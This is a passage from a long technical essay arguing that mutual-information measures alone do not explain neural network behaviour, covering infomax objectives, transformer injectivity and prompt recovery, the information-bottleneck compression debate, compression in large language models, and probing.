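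where z₁ and z₂ are the representations of two views, R₁ and R₂ are their covariance matrices, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant. The last term pulls the two views together. The other terms are close relatives of Linsker's ½ ln det(Q/B), and they prevent *collapse*, in which a network gives every input the same output or uses only some of its available dimensions. For example, two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 1 have a log determinant of 0. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1 it is −1.66, and if one feature stops varying it falls towards a very low value set by ε.

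The method performed as well as the leading alternatives or better, without negative samples. This supports infomax as a source of good designs. But the method's objective is no longer Shannon information, and the changes that make it practical also make it sensitive to geometry, which does not affect mutual information.

Designers also have to decide what the information should be about. *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) describes mutual information as a "historical cornerstone" of methods that sort unlabelled data into groups, but one that later researchers increasingly had to supplement. A network that confidently sorts images into ten groups of equal size reaches the maximum mutual information for ten groups, 3.32 bits, whether it sorts by object, by background colour or by a fixed list of random assignments. Researchers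 can rule out many of the useless solutions by requiring an image to stay in the same group after cropping or colour changes, but then their choice of alterations determines much of what the network learns.

The most direct recent defence of infomax is by Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*. They start from the Donsker–Varadhan bound and derive two ways to train a network with it, either updating two encoders in turn or updating a shared encoder for both views at once. They argue that most popular methods approximate one or the other. One example is Barlow Twins, a method named after Horace Barlow, which makes each feature agree across two views while removing correlations between different features. With a dot-product critic and several approximations, the bound becomes roughly

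Σ_i C_ii − Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²,

where C_ij is the correlation between feature i of one view and feature j of the other. This closely matches the Barlow Twins objective with its sign reversed.

They also tested SimSiam, which uses no negatives and avoids collapse with a small extra network called a *predictor*. Without the predictor, it collapsed. When they replaced its loss with their information bound, it worked without the predictor and reached 88.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.7% for the original. So the theory was right that the predictor had been keeping the outputs different from one another.

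But more information again did not produce better features. Among the methods that update two encoders in turn, Sabby and colleagues' minimal version had the highest estimated information on CIFAR-10 under all three of their estimators. Its accuracy there was 88.6%, compared with 91.3% for the best competitor. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet it trailed by about 10 points, though it was trained with smaller batches. The researchers conclude that maximising information is necessary to prevent collapse but not sufficient for the best performance.

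Mutual information between views is necessary only in a limited sense. A collapsed network has none, so a network must keep some to be useful at all. But their critic is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and with that critic the Donsker–Varadhan bound can never exceed 1 nat (1.44 bits), however much information the views share. By comparison, distinguishing ten equally likely classes takes 3.32 bits. Differences in such a low bound can't explain why one network's features are much better than another's, except through how maximizing the bound arranges those features.

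## The argument against information as an explanation, and its first premise

When researchers trained networks to maximise information, the amount of information turned out to be a poor guide to which features were useful. A more general argument applies to any trained network, whatever its objective was:

1. Mutual information can be identical in networks that compute different things.
2. A network can carry information that it never uses.
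3. To explain a behaviour, we have to say what would change it.

Therefore, information measures alone do not explain behaviour.

The word "alone" matters, because even if the argument succeeds, information could still be evidence for an explanation, or part of one. If premise 1 is true, someone who knows only how much information each layer has can't work out what the network computes. Premise 2 would still be an objection to explaining the network by information if premise 1 were false, since the information in a layer might have no effect on the output. Premise 3 is a view about explanation, and someone who only wants to know where the weights came from could reject it. Premise 1 is the most mathematical of the three and the easiest to check.

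### Two bits and an exclusive-or

Suppose the input is two fair bits, x₁ and x₂. Layer A copies them. Layer B copies x₁ but replaces x₂ with x₁ XOR x₂ (*exclusive-or*), which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match.

| Input | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each layer gives the four inputs four different codes, so it preserves all 2 bits of information about the input, including the 1 bit about whether the two input bits differ.

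Suppose a linear readout has to detect whether x₁ and x₂ differ. It computes a weighted sum az₁ + bz₂ of the layer's two units and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold t. With layer B, it can use the second unit alone. With layer A, it has to output "yes" for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so a and b must both be above t. It also has to output "no" for (0, 0), so t can't be negative. But then a + b is more than 2t, which is at least t, so the readout wrongly outputs "yes" for (1, 1). No choice of weights and threshold gets more than three of the four inputs right. If the readout has to compute x₂ instead, layer A works and layer B doesn't, because x₂ is the exclusive-or of layer B's two units.

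The two networks can also behave differently without any difference in information. If each has the same final layer, which outputs the second hidden unit, the first network outputs x₂ and the second outputs x₁ XOR x₂. Both have 2 bits about the input in the hidden layer and 1 bit in the output, yet they give different answers whenever x₁ is 1, which is half the time.

Premise 1 is only that the information *can* be identical, so this is enough to prove it. But the premise would matter little if such matches were rare in real networks.

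### Why the measure degenerates

Most trained networks are deterministic when in use, so the same input X always produces the same activity Z in a given layer. With discrete inputs, the conditional entropy H(Z|X) is therefore zero, and I(X;Z) equals H(Z). If the layer also gives every input a different code, H(Z) equals H(X), and the mutual information depends only on how often the experimenter presents each input.

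With continuous inputs, the mutual information is usually infinite. Suppose X is a random number between 0 and 1 and the layer copies it exactly. The first ten binary digits of Z provide 10 bits about X, the first thousand provide 1,000, and the digits never end. The information in Linsker's formula for a noisy cell also grows without limit as the noise goes to zero.

*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* (2021) describes Amjad and Geiger's general version of this result, which covers networks with continuous inputs and common smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The review calls the resulting measures "vacuous" because they have no relation to the network's complexity.

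A layer can discard part of its input and still have infinite mutual information with it. This happens, for example, when the input is two independent continuous numbers and the layer keeps only one of them.

Measuring information about the label avoids the infinity but doesn't solve the whole problem. A representation is *sufficient* for a task if it keeps all the information the input contains about the label. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (2019) points out that sufficiency alone is trivial to achieve, because any invertible function of the input is sufficient.

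### The injectivity theorem for language models

Tschannen and colleagues had to build their encoders to be invertible. An ordinary language model may keep different prompts distinct without being built to, even though many of its steps can send different vectors to the same result. For example, one common step rescales a list of numbers to a standard mean and variance, so two lists that differ only by a constant added to every number come out the same. But there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, and they land on scattered points in a continuous space, so a step that merges some points in that space needn't merge any of the points that prompts land on.

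Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that it almost never does. Their theorem covers *decoder-only transformers*, the design behind most large language models. Such a model keeps a list of numbers, called a state, for each token in the prompt, and updates all the states layer by layer. Components called *attention heads* let each position draw on earlier ones. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model uses that position's final state to predict the next token.

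A function is *injective*, or one-to-one, if it never gives two inputs the same output. The theorem says that the function from prompts to final last-token states is injective with probability 1, provided that:

- the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite;
- each block of the network has at least one attention head;
- every component is *real-analytic*, which means roughly that it is smooth enough for a power series to describe it exactly near any point;
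- the initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian;
- training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof starts with two different prompts. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the network has weights θ, so the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume. For example, w² − 1 is zero only at w = 1 and w = −1, and a weight drawn from a bell curve has no chance of landing exactly on either.

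It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ at the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues choose weights that make the last state record the final token and its position. If the difference comes earlier, they choose weights that make one attention head bring information about the first mismatched token to the last position. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that make *any* pair collide also form a set with no volume, and random initial weights almost surely avoid it.

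Training could still cause collisions if it pulled many starting weights onto that set. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. In a toy network with one weight w and loss w²/2, a step of size 1 would send every starting weight to 0, while a smaller step would only shrink the weight. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a transformer's training steps can stretch and bend a region of weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps, even if each step uses only part of the training data.

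One can still build a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens in the vocabulary the same initial vector. Von Strauss (2025) notes in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the proof also does not cover some ordinary practices, including clipping large updates and training in low-precision arithmetic.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in real models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest to those of other prompts, extended each with every token in the vocabulary,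 and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs.

They also recovered prompts from the states. Each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so their algorithm can work from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but the algorithm needs the states at every position.

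### The same information at every layer

In these models, the final last-token state is computed from any earlier layer, taken as the states at all positions. By the data processing inequality,

H(X) = I(X; final state) ≤ I(X; layer) ≤ H(X),

so every layer has exactly H(X) bits about the prompt. If an experimenter chooses uniformly from 100,000 prompts, that is 16.6 bits in the first layer and 16.6 bits in the last, before training and after it. A different model that meets the same conditions also has 16.6 bits throughout, even if it gives different answers to every prompt.

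Under similar assumptions, von Strauss extends the result to the last-token state of each layer separately. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output probabilities. In ideal arithmetic, then, even a model's exact next-token probabilities identify the whole prompt.

Networks with the same ideal information can differ greatly in how much of it can be recovered. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, argues that on a finite dataset practically every language model gives different inputs different states. Badger froze several small transformers and trained a decoder to reconstruct 512-token passages from the last-token state. The decoder recovered 4.7% of tokens from an untrained model, 5.0% from a model trained to predict the next token, and 33.5% from a model trained to reproduce its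 input. The decoder's limits may explain some of the missing tokens, but mutual information can't explain the gap between the models if each of them gives different inputs different states.

Results also depend on the search method. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) applied a different algorithm to GPT-2's states at every position. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly at its standard setting and 97.5% with a longer and wider search. Most failures involved common function words, whose token vectors have many close neighbours. The theorem guarantees that the states differ, but not that they differ enough to be easy to distinguish.

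### Finite precision

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the theorem can't hold exactly for every prompt on a real machine. In 16-bit arithmetic, the 4,096 numbers in one state of Llama-3.1-8B can hold at most 65,536 bits. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 17 bits per token. This means there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states, so some of those prompts must produce the same state.

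Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, but structured prompts can collide too. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final states of some pairs of different prompts get closer as the prompts get longer. Eventually the difference is too small for the computer to represent. This is compatible with the injectivity theorem, which requires only that the difference isn't exactly zero.

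For ordinary prompts of moderate length, rounding has to be coarse to cause collisions. Von Strauss rounded the states of several models and found no collisions at 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs. Even this many collisions would remove very little information from a large sample. If 100,000 equally likely prompts contained 1,713 colliding pairs, with no prompt in more than one pair, the mutual information would fall from 16.61 bits to 16.58.

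Finite precision therefore makes the values at different layers nearly equal instead of exactly equal. Coarser rounding can produce larger differences, but these depend on the grid the researcher chooses. This matters when researchers sort activity into bins to look for compression.

### Noise

Noise also makes mutual information finite and can reveal differences between layers that are equivalent without it. Suppose each unit in layers A and B flips 10% of the time, independently of the other.

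| Information about | Noisy layer A (bits) | Noisy layer B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole input | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| x₂ | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| x₁ XOR x₂ | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Layer B is now better for reporting whether the bits differ, because one of its units gives the answer directly. With Layer A, you have to combine two unreliable units, and the result is wrong 18% of the time. Both layers still carry the same total information about the input, much as rotating the outputs of Linsker's linear layer changed what each cell did but not how much information the layer conveyed.

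In a biological cell the noise is real, and it limits what later cells can do. In a deterministic network the researcher has to add noise, and the measured information depends on how much they add. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains that adding Gaussian noise surrounds each input's representation with a cloud, and information falls when the clouds overlap more. The measure therefore tracks distances between representations, which may be useful to know. But if we divide a layer's activity by ten and multiply the next layer's weights by ten, the network computes exactly what it did before, yet with added noise of variance 1, a unit whose signal had variance 3 now conveys 0.02 bits instead of 1. So added noise can also produce the reverse problem, where networks that compute the same thing have different information.

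### Which variables to measure

A better objection to premise 1 is that mutual information between a whole layer and the whole input is the wrong quantity. In the LessWrong post *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, johnswentworth (2023) suggested that a randomly initialised network throws away nearly all information by default, so training has to build channels to carry it. Erik Jenner replied with a counterexample. If all the layers have the same width, and each applies a random square weight matrix followed by an invertible function, the whole network is invertible with probability 1, and its output has the maximum possible information about its input. Jenner suggested that a random network fails to pass information on "in an easily usable way", which mutual information doesn't capture.

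In reply, johnswentworth agreed that this was probably right for the simplest way of modelling a network, but suggested treating the weights as unknown. To see what difference this makes, suppose that a network multiplies its input by a weight w, and that both the input and w are equally likely to be 1 or −1. Someone who knows w can work out the input from the output, so the mutual information is 1 bit. For someone who doesn't know w, it is zero. Treating the weights as unknown therefore gives a measure that isn't trivial. But it describes a population of possible networks, whereas someone who asks why a particular model gave a particular answer already has its weights. (The suggestion came with a warning that it might be too hard to compute.)

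We can also keep the weights fixed and choose narrower variables. In the noiseless example, the second unit of layer A has no information about whether the input bits differ, while the second unit of layer B has 1 bit. In a language model, we could measure how much information a randomly sampled next token carries about the prompt. For an untrained model that gives nearly the same probabilities for every prompt, this amount is close to zero, even if the exact probabilities identify the prompt. For a trained model, it can be several bits.

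Even these narrower measures can't distinguish a model that answers every yes-or-no question correctly from one that answers every question incorrectly. Both models' answers carry the same amount of information about the correct answers, just as a channel that flips every digit loses no information. Log loss would distinguish the models, because it depends on which answer each one gives.

Premise 1 is therefore true of any single mutual information, but how much it matters depends on the variables. For a whole deterministic layer and the whole input, we should expect identical or nearly identical values, so we learn almost nothing from the measure about what the network computes. For one unit and one property of the input, a match is no longer guaranteed, and several such measurements together can rule out many hypotheses about the network. But a researcher needs to have those hypotheses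 first. For example, someone who measures how much information the second unit carries about x₁ XOR x₂ already suspects that the network computes it.

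## Do networks compress their inputs as they learn?

The best-known attempt to explain deep learning with mutual information relies on the information that a whole layer has about the whole input, which we should expect to stay constant. Naftali Tishby and colleagues argued that networks generalise well because, during training, their layers discard information about the input that isn't needed to predict the label.

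### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the *information bottleneck* in 1999. The aim is to find the representation Z that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y),

where X is the input, Y is a target such as the label, and β is a positive number that sets how much a bit about the target is worth. Infomax maximises I(X;Z). The bottleneck treats I(X;Z) as a cost, which is worth paying only for information about Y.

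In the earlier exclusive-or example, let the label be whether the two input bits differ. A layer that copies both bits has 2 bits of information about the input and 1 bit about the label, while a single unit that computes the exclusive-or has 1 bit about each. Infomax favours the copy because it keeps more information about the input. Under the bottleneck with β = 2, where a lower score is better, the copy scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the single unit scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the single unit is better. If β is below 1, the single unit scores above 0, and the best representation is a constant, which scores 0.

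The amount of information a representation has about the input, I(X;Z), limits how much it can have about the target, I(Z;Y). The *bottleneck bound* is the curve that gives this limit for each value of I(X;Z). Researchers draw it in the *information plane*, a graph with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves as the network learns, and a layer that compresses its input moves left.

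In the task that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby studied, the 4,096 input patterns form 64 groups, and all the patterns in a group have the same label probabilities. A layer could therefore keep only which group the input belongs to without losing any information about the label. That takes at most 6 bits, compared with 12 to identify the exact pattern.

### A fitting phase and a compression phase

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks on 85% of the patterns, each starting from different random weights. The hidden units used *tanh*, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in the same bin as identical.

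During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input while mostly continuing to gain information about the label. The layers ended up close to the bottleneck bound.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in training. The usual training method, *stochastic gradient descent*, estimates each adjustment to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Once the errors are small, the adjustments from different batches mostly cancel out, and the weights drift at random within the region where errors stay small. They argued that this drift maximises H(X|Z) and so minimises I(X;Z). They believed this compression was largely why deep networks avoid *overfitting*, where a network does well on the training examples but badly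 on new ones.

This would explain generalisation without describing what any unit computes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded that attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless", because so many different sets of weights perform equally well. But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, and they attributed much of the overfitting to this compression.

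### How bins turn clustering into lost information

Tanh is reversible, so layers with almost any weights keep all 12 bits of information about the input throughout training. Any measured decrease must therefore come from sorting the activations into bins.

We can see how this happens with a single unit that Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) describe in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. Its input x is −3, −1, 1 or 3, and it has to separate 3 from the other values. The trained unit computes roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight w grows during training. If the four inputs are equally likely and we use 30 bins, we get the following results:

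| Weight w | Outputs for −3, −1, 1 and 3 | Occupied bins | Measured information about the input (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.485, −0.319, −0.129, 0.070 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1.000, −1.000, −0.989, 0.885 | 2 | 0.81 |

The four outputs differ in every row (the first two differ by about 0.000004 in the last row), so the exact information is always 2 bits. But as the weight grows, the outputs for the three inputs with the same label get so close to −1 that they fall into one bin. The measured information drops to 0.81 bits, which is exactly the information in the label, so the unit seems to have discarded everything else. With 2,000 bins instead of 30, the measured information in the last row would be 1.5 bits.

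*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) gives a similar example for a whole layer. If 512 inputs form four tight clusters, one for each class, and each cluster falls in its own bin, the measured information is 2 bits, but the exact information is 9 bits.

### Tests of the theory

If the compression comes from outputs crowding together at the ends of the tanh curve, it should depend on the curve's shape. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replaced tanh with the more widely used ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive outputs over more bins. In the ReLU layers, the measured information about the input rose throughout training, and the network still generalised well.

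Saxe and colleagues then removed the randomness from training by computing every weight adjustment from the whole training set, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. Saxe and colleagues also objected to the theoretical argument. Random wandering makes it uncertain which weights a training run will end with, whereas H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about the *input* when the weights are fixed. There is no general reason why maximising the first should maximise the second.

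Compression and generalisation also occurred without each other. Saxe and colleagues trained two linear networks, one that generalised well and one that badly overfitted, and found no compression in either. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the original patterns compressed their inputs but still overfitted.

They did find a narrower kind of compression. In a task with 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, a linear network's total information about the input never fell, but its information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. The drop happened while the network was still learning to use the relevant inputs, not in a separate phase. This fits the idea that a network has to learn to ignore noise, but researchers can detect the compression only if they know which inputs are irrelevant.

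In the public review of Saxe and colleagues' paper, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the group didn't know how to estimate mutual information correctly, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still didn't find both phases, according to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*.

One way to avoid this dispute over estimation is to make the noise part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues added a small random number to the output of every hidden unit, both during and after training, so that the network really did lose the difference between very similar outputs. A little noise hardly affected performance. On handwritten digits, networks made about 50 errors on the validation set with or without it.

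Goldfeld and colleagues trained a noisy tanh network on Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's task. Information about the input rose as the activity for different inputs spread out, and fell as the activity for inputs of the same class clustered together. When they constrained the weights so that most units stayed away from the flat ends of the tanh curve, this compression almost disappeared, yet accuracy was slightly higher (98% instead of 97%). They also found compression in a linear network, so the flat ends aren't the only possible cause.

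The other way is to round the activity inside the network. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which each unit could take only 256 values, so they could calculate the information exactly. On the same task, the output layer compressed in every experiment. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. When they allowed only 16 values, the results looked more like those from binning, but the networks also fitted the data less well. This suggests that coarse bins leave out distinctions that the network needs.

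Lorenzen and colleagues also trained a ReLU network, whose hidden layers narrowed to two units, on handwritten digits. This network showed small compression phases but reached only about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and only their last layer lost a noticeable amount of information. So Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's result was not purely an artefact of binning, but there was less compression to explain in the networks that performed better.

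Of the 20 studies in Geiger's review, six found compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv, the first author of the 2017 paper, also worked on one of the five studies that found no compression. That study examined infinite collections of infinitely wide networks and later became part of the dissertation *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022).

Geiger warns against treating all these results as direct contradictions, because different estimators measure different things. Most of the reported compression could reflect activity shrinking or clustering, without any loss of Shannon information. Geiger also finds the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation more convincing than the evidence for one, though some studies found that the two occur together in the output layer.

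The claim that compression explains why deep networks generalise therefore does not hold in general. (A later section covers the philosopher Tim Räz's defence of the theory.) The evidence for clustering by class is much stronger. Geiger concludes that the information plane is still a useful picture of this geometry, if researchers account for how they estimated the information.

### Compression in large language models

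The strongest current case for the bottleneck theory is *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to language models with billions of weights. Conklin and colleagues argue that training a language model is a form of lossy compression that keeps the information relevant to predicting text. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin illustrates lossy compression with a 25-megabyte photograph that shrinks to 3 megabytes as a JPEG file by leaving out details people rarely notice.

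Thirty bins for each of several thousand units would take far too much memory, so they use a *soft-entropy estimator*. It works as follows:

1. Scale each of the model's states to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 reference directions at random.
3. For each state, divide a total weight of 1 among the reference directions, giving more to those that are closer.
4. Average these weights over all the states in a layer and compute the entropy of the result.
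5. Do the same for only those states that share a label, such as the current token, and average the resulting entropies over labels according to how common each label is.
6. Subtract the second entropy from the first, and average over the model's layers.

The result is an estimate of the mutual information between the label and the direction of the state. Conklin and colleagues divide it by the largest possible entropy, log 100, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1.

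For a language model, X is the text so far and Y is the text that follows. Most long passages occur only once, so there are too few examples to estimate their probabilities. Conklin and colleagues replace each passage with an *n-gram*, a short run of tokens. In the simplest case, X is the current token and Y is the next one. They also use runs of two, three and four tokens for both X and Y, though the estimates for four are less reliable because each run is rare.

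Conklin and colleagues applied this to OLMo2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Using 10,000 samples of web text, they found that information about both the current and the next token rose early in training. Then, as the model's predictions improved more slowly, it lost information about the current token but kept information about the next one. This closely resembles the two phases described in 2017. With longer runs of tokens, both kinds of information fell in the second phase. They suggest this happens because preceding and following text are so alike that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

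The 32-billion-weight version followed a similar path, but after the first phase the 1-billion version's information values oscillated and moved slowly away from the bound. A 1.7-billion-weight model from another family, SmolLM2, also failed to approach the bound. Conklin and colleagues conclude that small models struggle to compress complex data. But size can't be the only factor, because in the Pythia family the 1.4-billion model compressed and the 6.9-billion model was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues point out that the Pythia models were trained on only about 7.5% as much text as the OLMo2 models, so the 6.9-billion model may not have trained for long enough.

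The word "optimal", which Conklin and colleagues use for models near the bound, also calls for caution. They couldn't calculate the true bound for such large vocabularies, so they used the straight line on which I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z), and they acknowledge that the true bound may be lower. The line is also no longer a strict limit when a few tokens stand in for the whole preceding text. For example, in a text that alternates between two randomly chosen tokens (ABABAB), a state that recorded only the previous token would identify the next token exactly but carry no information about the current one, so it would lie above the line. A ratio near 1 therefore shows that the states carry about as much measured information about the next few tokens as about the last few, but a better representation may still exist.

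### What the models forget

The claim that language models forget is compatible with the injectivity theorem, by which different prompts almost never produce the same final state. Suppose there are only two tokens, equally common, and two reference directions. If states for the first token divide their weight 90/10 between the directions and states for the second divide it 10/90, the estimator gives 0.531 bits, as for the noisy channel in the first section. If the divisions later in training are 60/40 and 40/60, it gives only 0.029 bits. The exact information is 1 bit both times, because each token still has its own distinct state.

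The estimator therefore measures how strongly the directions of states cluster by label. Its resolution depends on the number of reference directions and how sharply the weights favour the closest ones. This measure can fall even if the states preserve every detail of the prompt. The comparison with a JPEG is misleading here, because the exact original photograph can't be recovered from a JPEG, whereas researchers have recovered exact prompts from a language model's states.

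Models also forget some of their training data, because a model with 7 billion weights can't store trillions of tokens of text word for word. A fall in I(X;Z) doesn't measure this loss, since I(X;Z) concerns the text that the model is currently reading.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, found that information irrelevant to the task can survive inside a model. They showed images to three models that process pictures and text, and asked one-word questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states identified nearly every property tested with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours, sizes and materials of objects that the question didn't mention, though the position of the object in question was harder to identify. Some of this information survived in the *logits*, the scores that a model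 gives to possible next tokens. The scores for "yes" and "no" mostly reflected things that affected the answer, but a larger set of top scores also revealed the sphere's size and material.

These results count against the idea that a trained model's states keep only what the current answer needs. They don't refute Conklin and colleagues, who measured how coarse clustering changes during training. Fedzechkina and colleagues also raise a deeper problem. The bottleneck requires a particular target Y, but a general-purpose model may have to answer any follow-up question, including one about a detail that was irrelevant to the first question.

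### Preference information and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared 47 models using 10,000 samples from a collection of prompts, each with one answer labelled as preferred and another as rejected. They measured how much information each model's states contained about this label. This *preference information* had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the models' average scores on six benchmarks, which covered areas such as mathematics, scientific knowledge and following instructions.

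The ratio of I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z), the paper's measure of optimal compression, had a correlation of 0.52 with the same test scores, even though it was measured on ordinary web text. The ratio did not predict how well models follow precise instructions (correlation 0.07), but preference information did (0.39).

These correlations could be useful for choosing between models, since the measurements take much less computation than running many benchmarks. But they don't show that increasing a model's preference information would improve its scores. Developers with better data and training methods may produce models that both score higher and separate good answers from bad ones more clearly. Conklin and colleagues also computed the correlations with the number of weights held constant, but that doesn't account for differences in data or training. The 47 models also aren't independent tests, because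 they belong to only six families, whose members share much of their design.

Conklin and colleagues also note that the preferred answers are often more correct. A model whose states distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones will tend to have more preference information, and we would expect it to do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Preference information and test scores may therefore be correlated partly because they measure the same ability.

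A better test of cause and effect is to change the amount of compression and see whether performance changes. *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* (2025) describes a training method that alternates between learning to predict text and compressing the model's representations. The method halved a measure of the representations' entropy in GPT-2, a small language model, and reduced its prediction loss by 4.8%. On a separate multiplication task, it improved performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem by 35%. This is more direct evidence that compression can help, but the method also changes the training schedule, and its benefits could come from how it compresses rather than how much.

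### The case for studying whole models

Conklin and colleagues reply to the objection that none of this describes a mechanism. They argue that complex distributed systems "are not best understood in terms of their parts alone", and that their method describes learning across a whole model instead of in a single circuit or attention head. Studying one attention head in detail could not reveal that the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 models follow similar paths while the 1-billion-parameter model does not.

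This is a good reason to look for regularities in whole models as well as in their parts. The gas law also can't be found by watching one molecule. But physicists can derive it from the motion of molecules, and from the derivation they know when to expect it to fail, for example when a gas is so dense that its molecules attract one another. Conklin and colleagues have no comparable derivation of their pattern from a model's weights or its training rule. When the Pythia models didn't fit the pattern, the researchers could suggest that the larger one needed more data, but they had not been able to predict from the theory how much data a model of that size would need before it started to compress.

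## Information a network carries and information it uses

Premise 2 is that a network can carry information it never uses. Here, a network *uses* information if changing the activity that carries it would change the output for at least some inputs.

A network with two hidden units is enough to prove the premise. Its input is two bits, A and B. Each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they agree 90% of the time. The first hidden unit copies A, the second copies B, and the output copies the first unit. The second unit agrees with the output 90% of the time, so they share 0.531 bits of mutual information, the same amount as the input and output of the noisy channel in the first section. But flipping the first unit always changes the output, while flipping the second never does, because the output gives it a weight of zero.

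If A and B always agreed, each hidden unit would carry a full bit of information about the output. We could not then tell from any record of the network's ordinary activity, however long, which unit the output depends on. We would have to look at the weights or intervene. In this network, checking a single weight is enough, but in a deep network one unit can affect the output by a great many routes, so researchers usually have to intervene.

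### What a probe measures

Researchers usually look for information inside a network by keeping its weights fixed and training a *probe*, a small model that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, so a probe that is given only that word's representation can't tag it reliably unless the representation carries information about the rest of the sentence.

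A probe's high accuracy on new sentences is good evidence that the representations carry the information. By the bound for prediction loss, the mutual information is at least the entropy of the tags minus the probe's loss. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) probed BERT, an early language model that learned to fill in missing words. The English tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so BERT's representations carry at least about 3.38 bits about the tag.

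But Pimentel and colleagues also proved that the amount of information can't tell us what BERT contributes. Let S be a sentence, R its representation in BERT, and T the property. If every sentence gets a different representation, R is a reversible re-coding of S, so the data processing inequality applies in both directions and

I(T;R) = I(T;S).

They assumed that BERT gives different sentences different representations, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for a related family of models. A perfect probe would then do exactly as well with BERT's representation as with the sentence itself. Its result would measure how far sentences determine parts of speech, which is a fact about language.

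An imperfect probe can underestimate the information a representation carries. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. They assumed that BERT's representation of a word also identifies the word, in which case it must carry at least as much information about the word's part-of-speech tag as the fastText vector does. Yet the estimate for BERT was slightly lower in six of the eleven languages they tested (by 0.13 bits in Turkish). The shortfall must come from the difficulty of training a probe on limited data. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT gave higher estimates in every language, but by 12% at most.

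They concluded that researchers should study *ease of extraction* instead of the amount of information, but they didn't define the term. A later section covers attempts to define it, such as the method in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

### Control tasks

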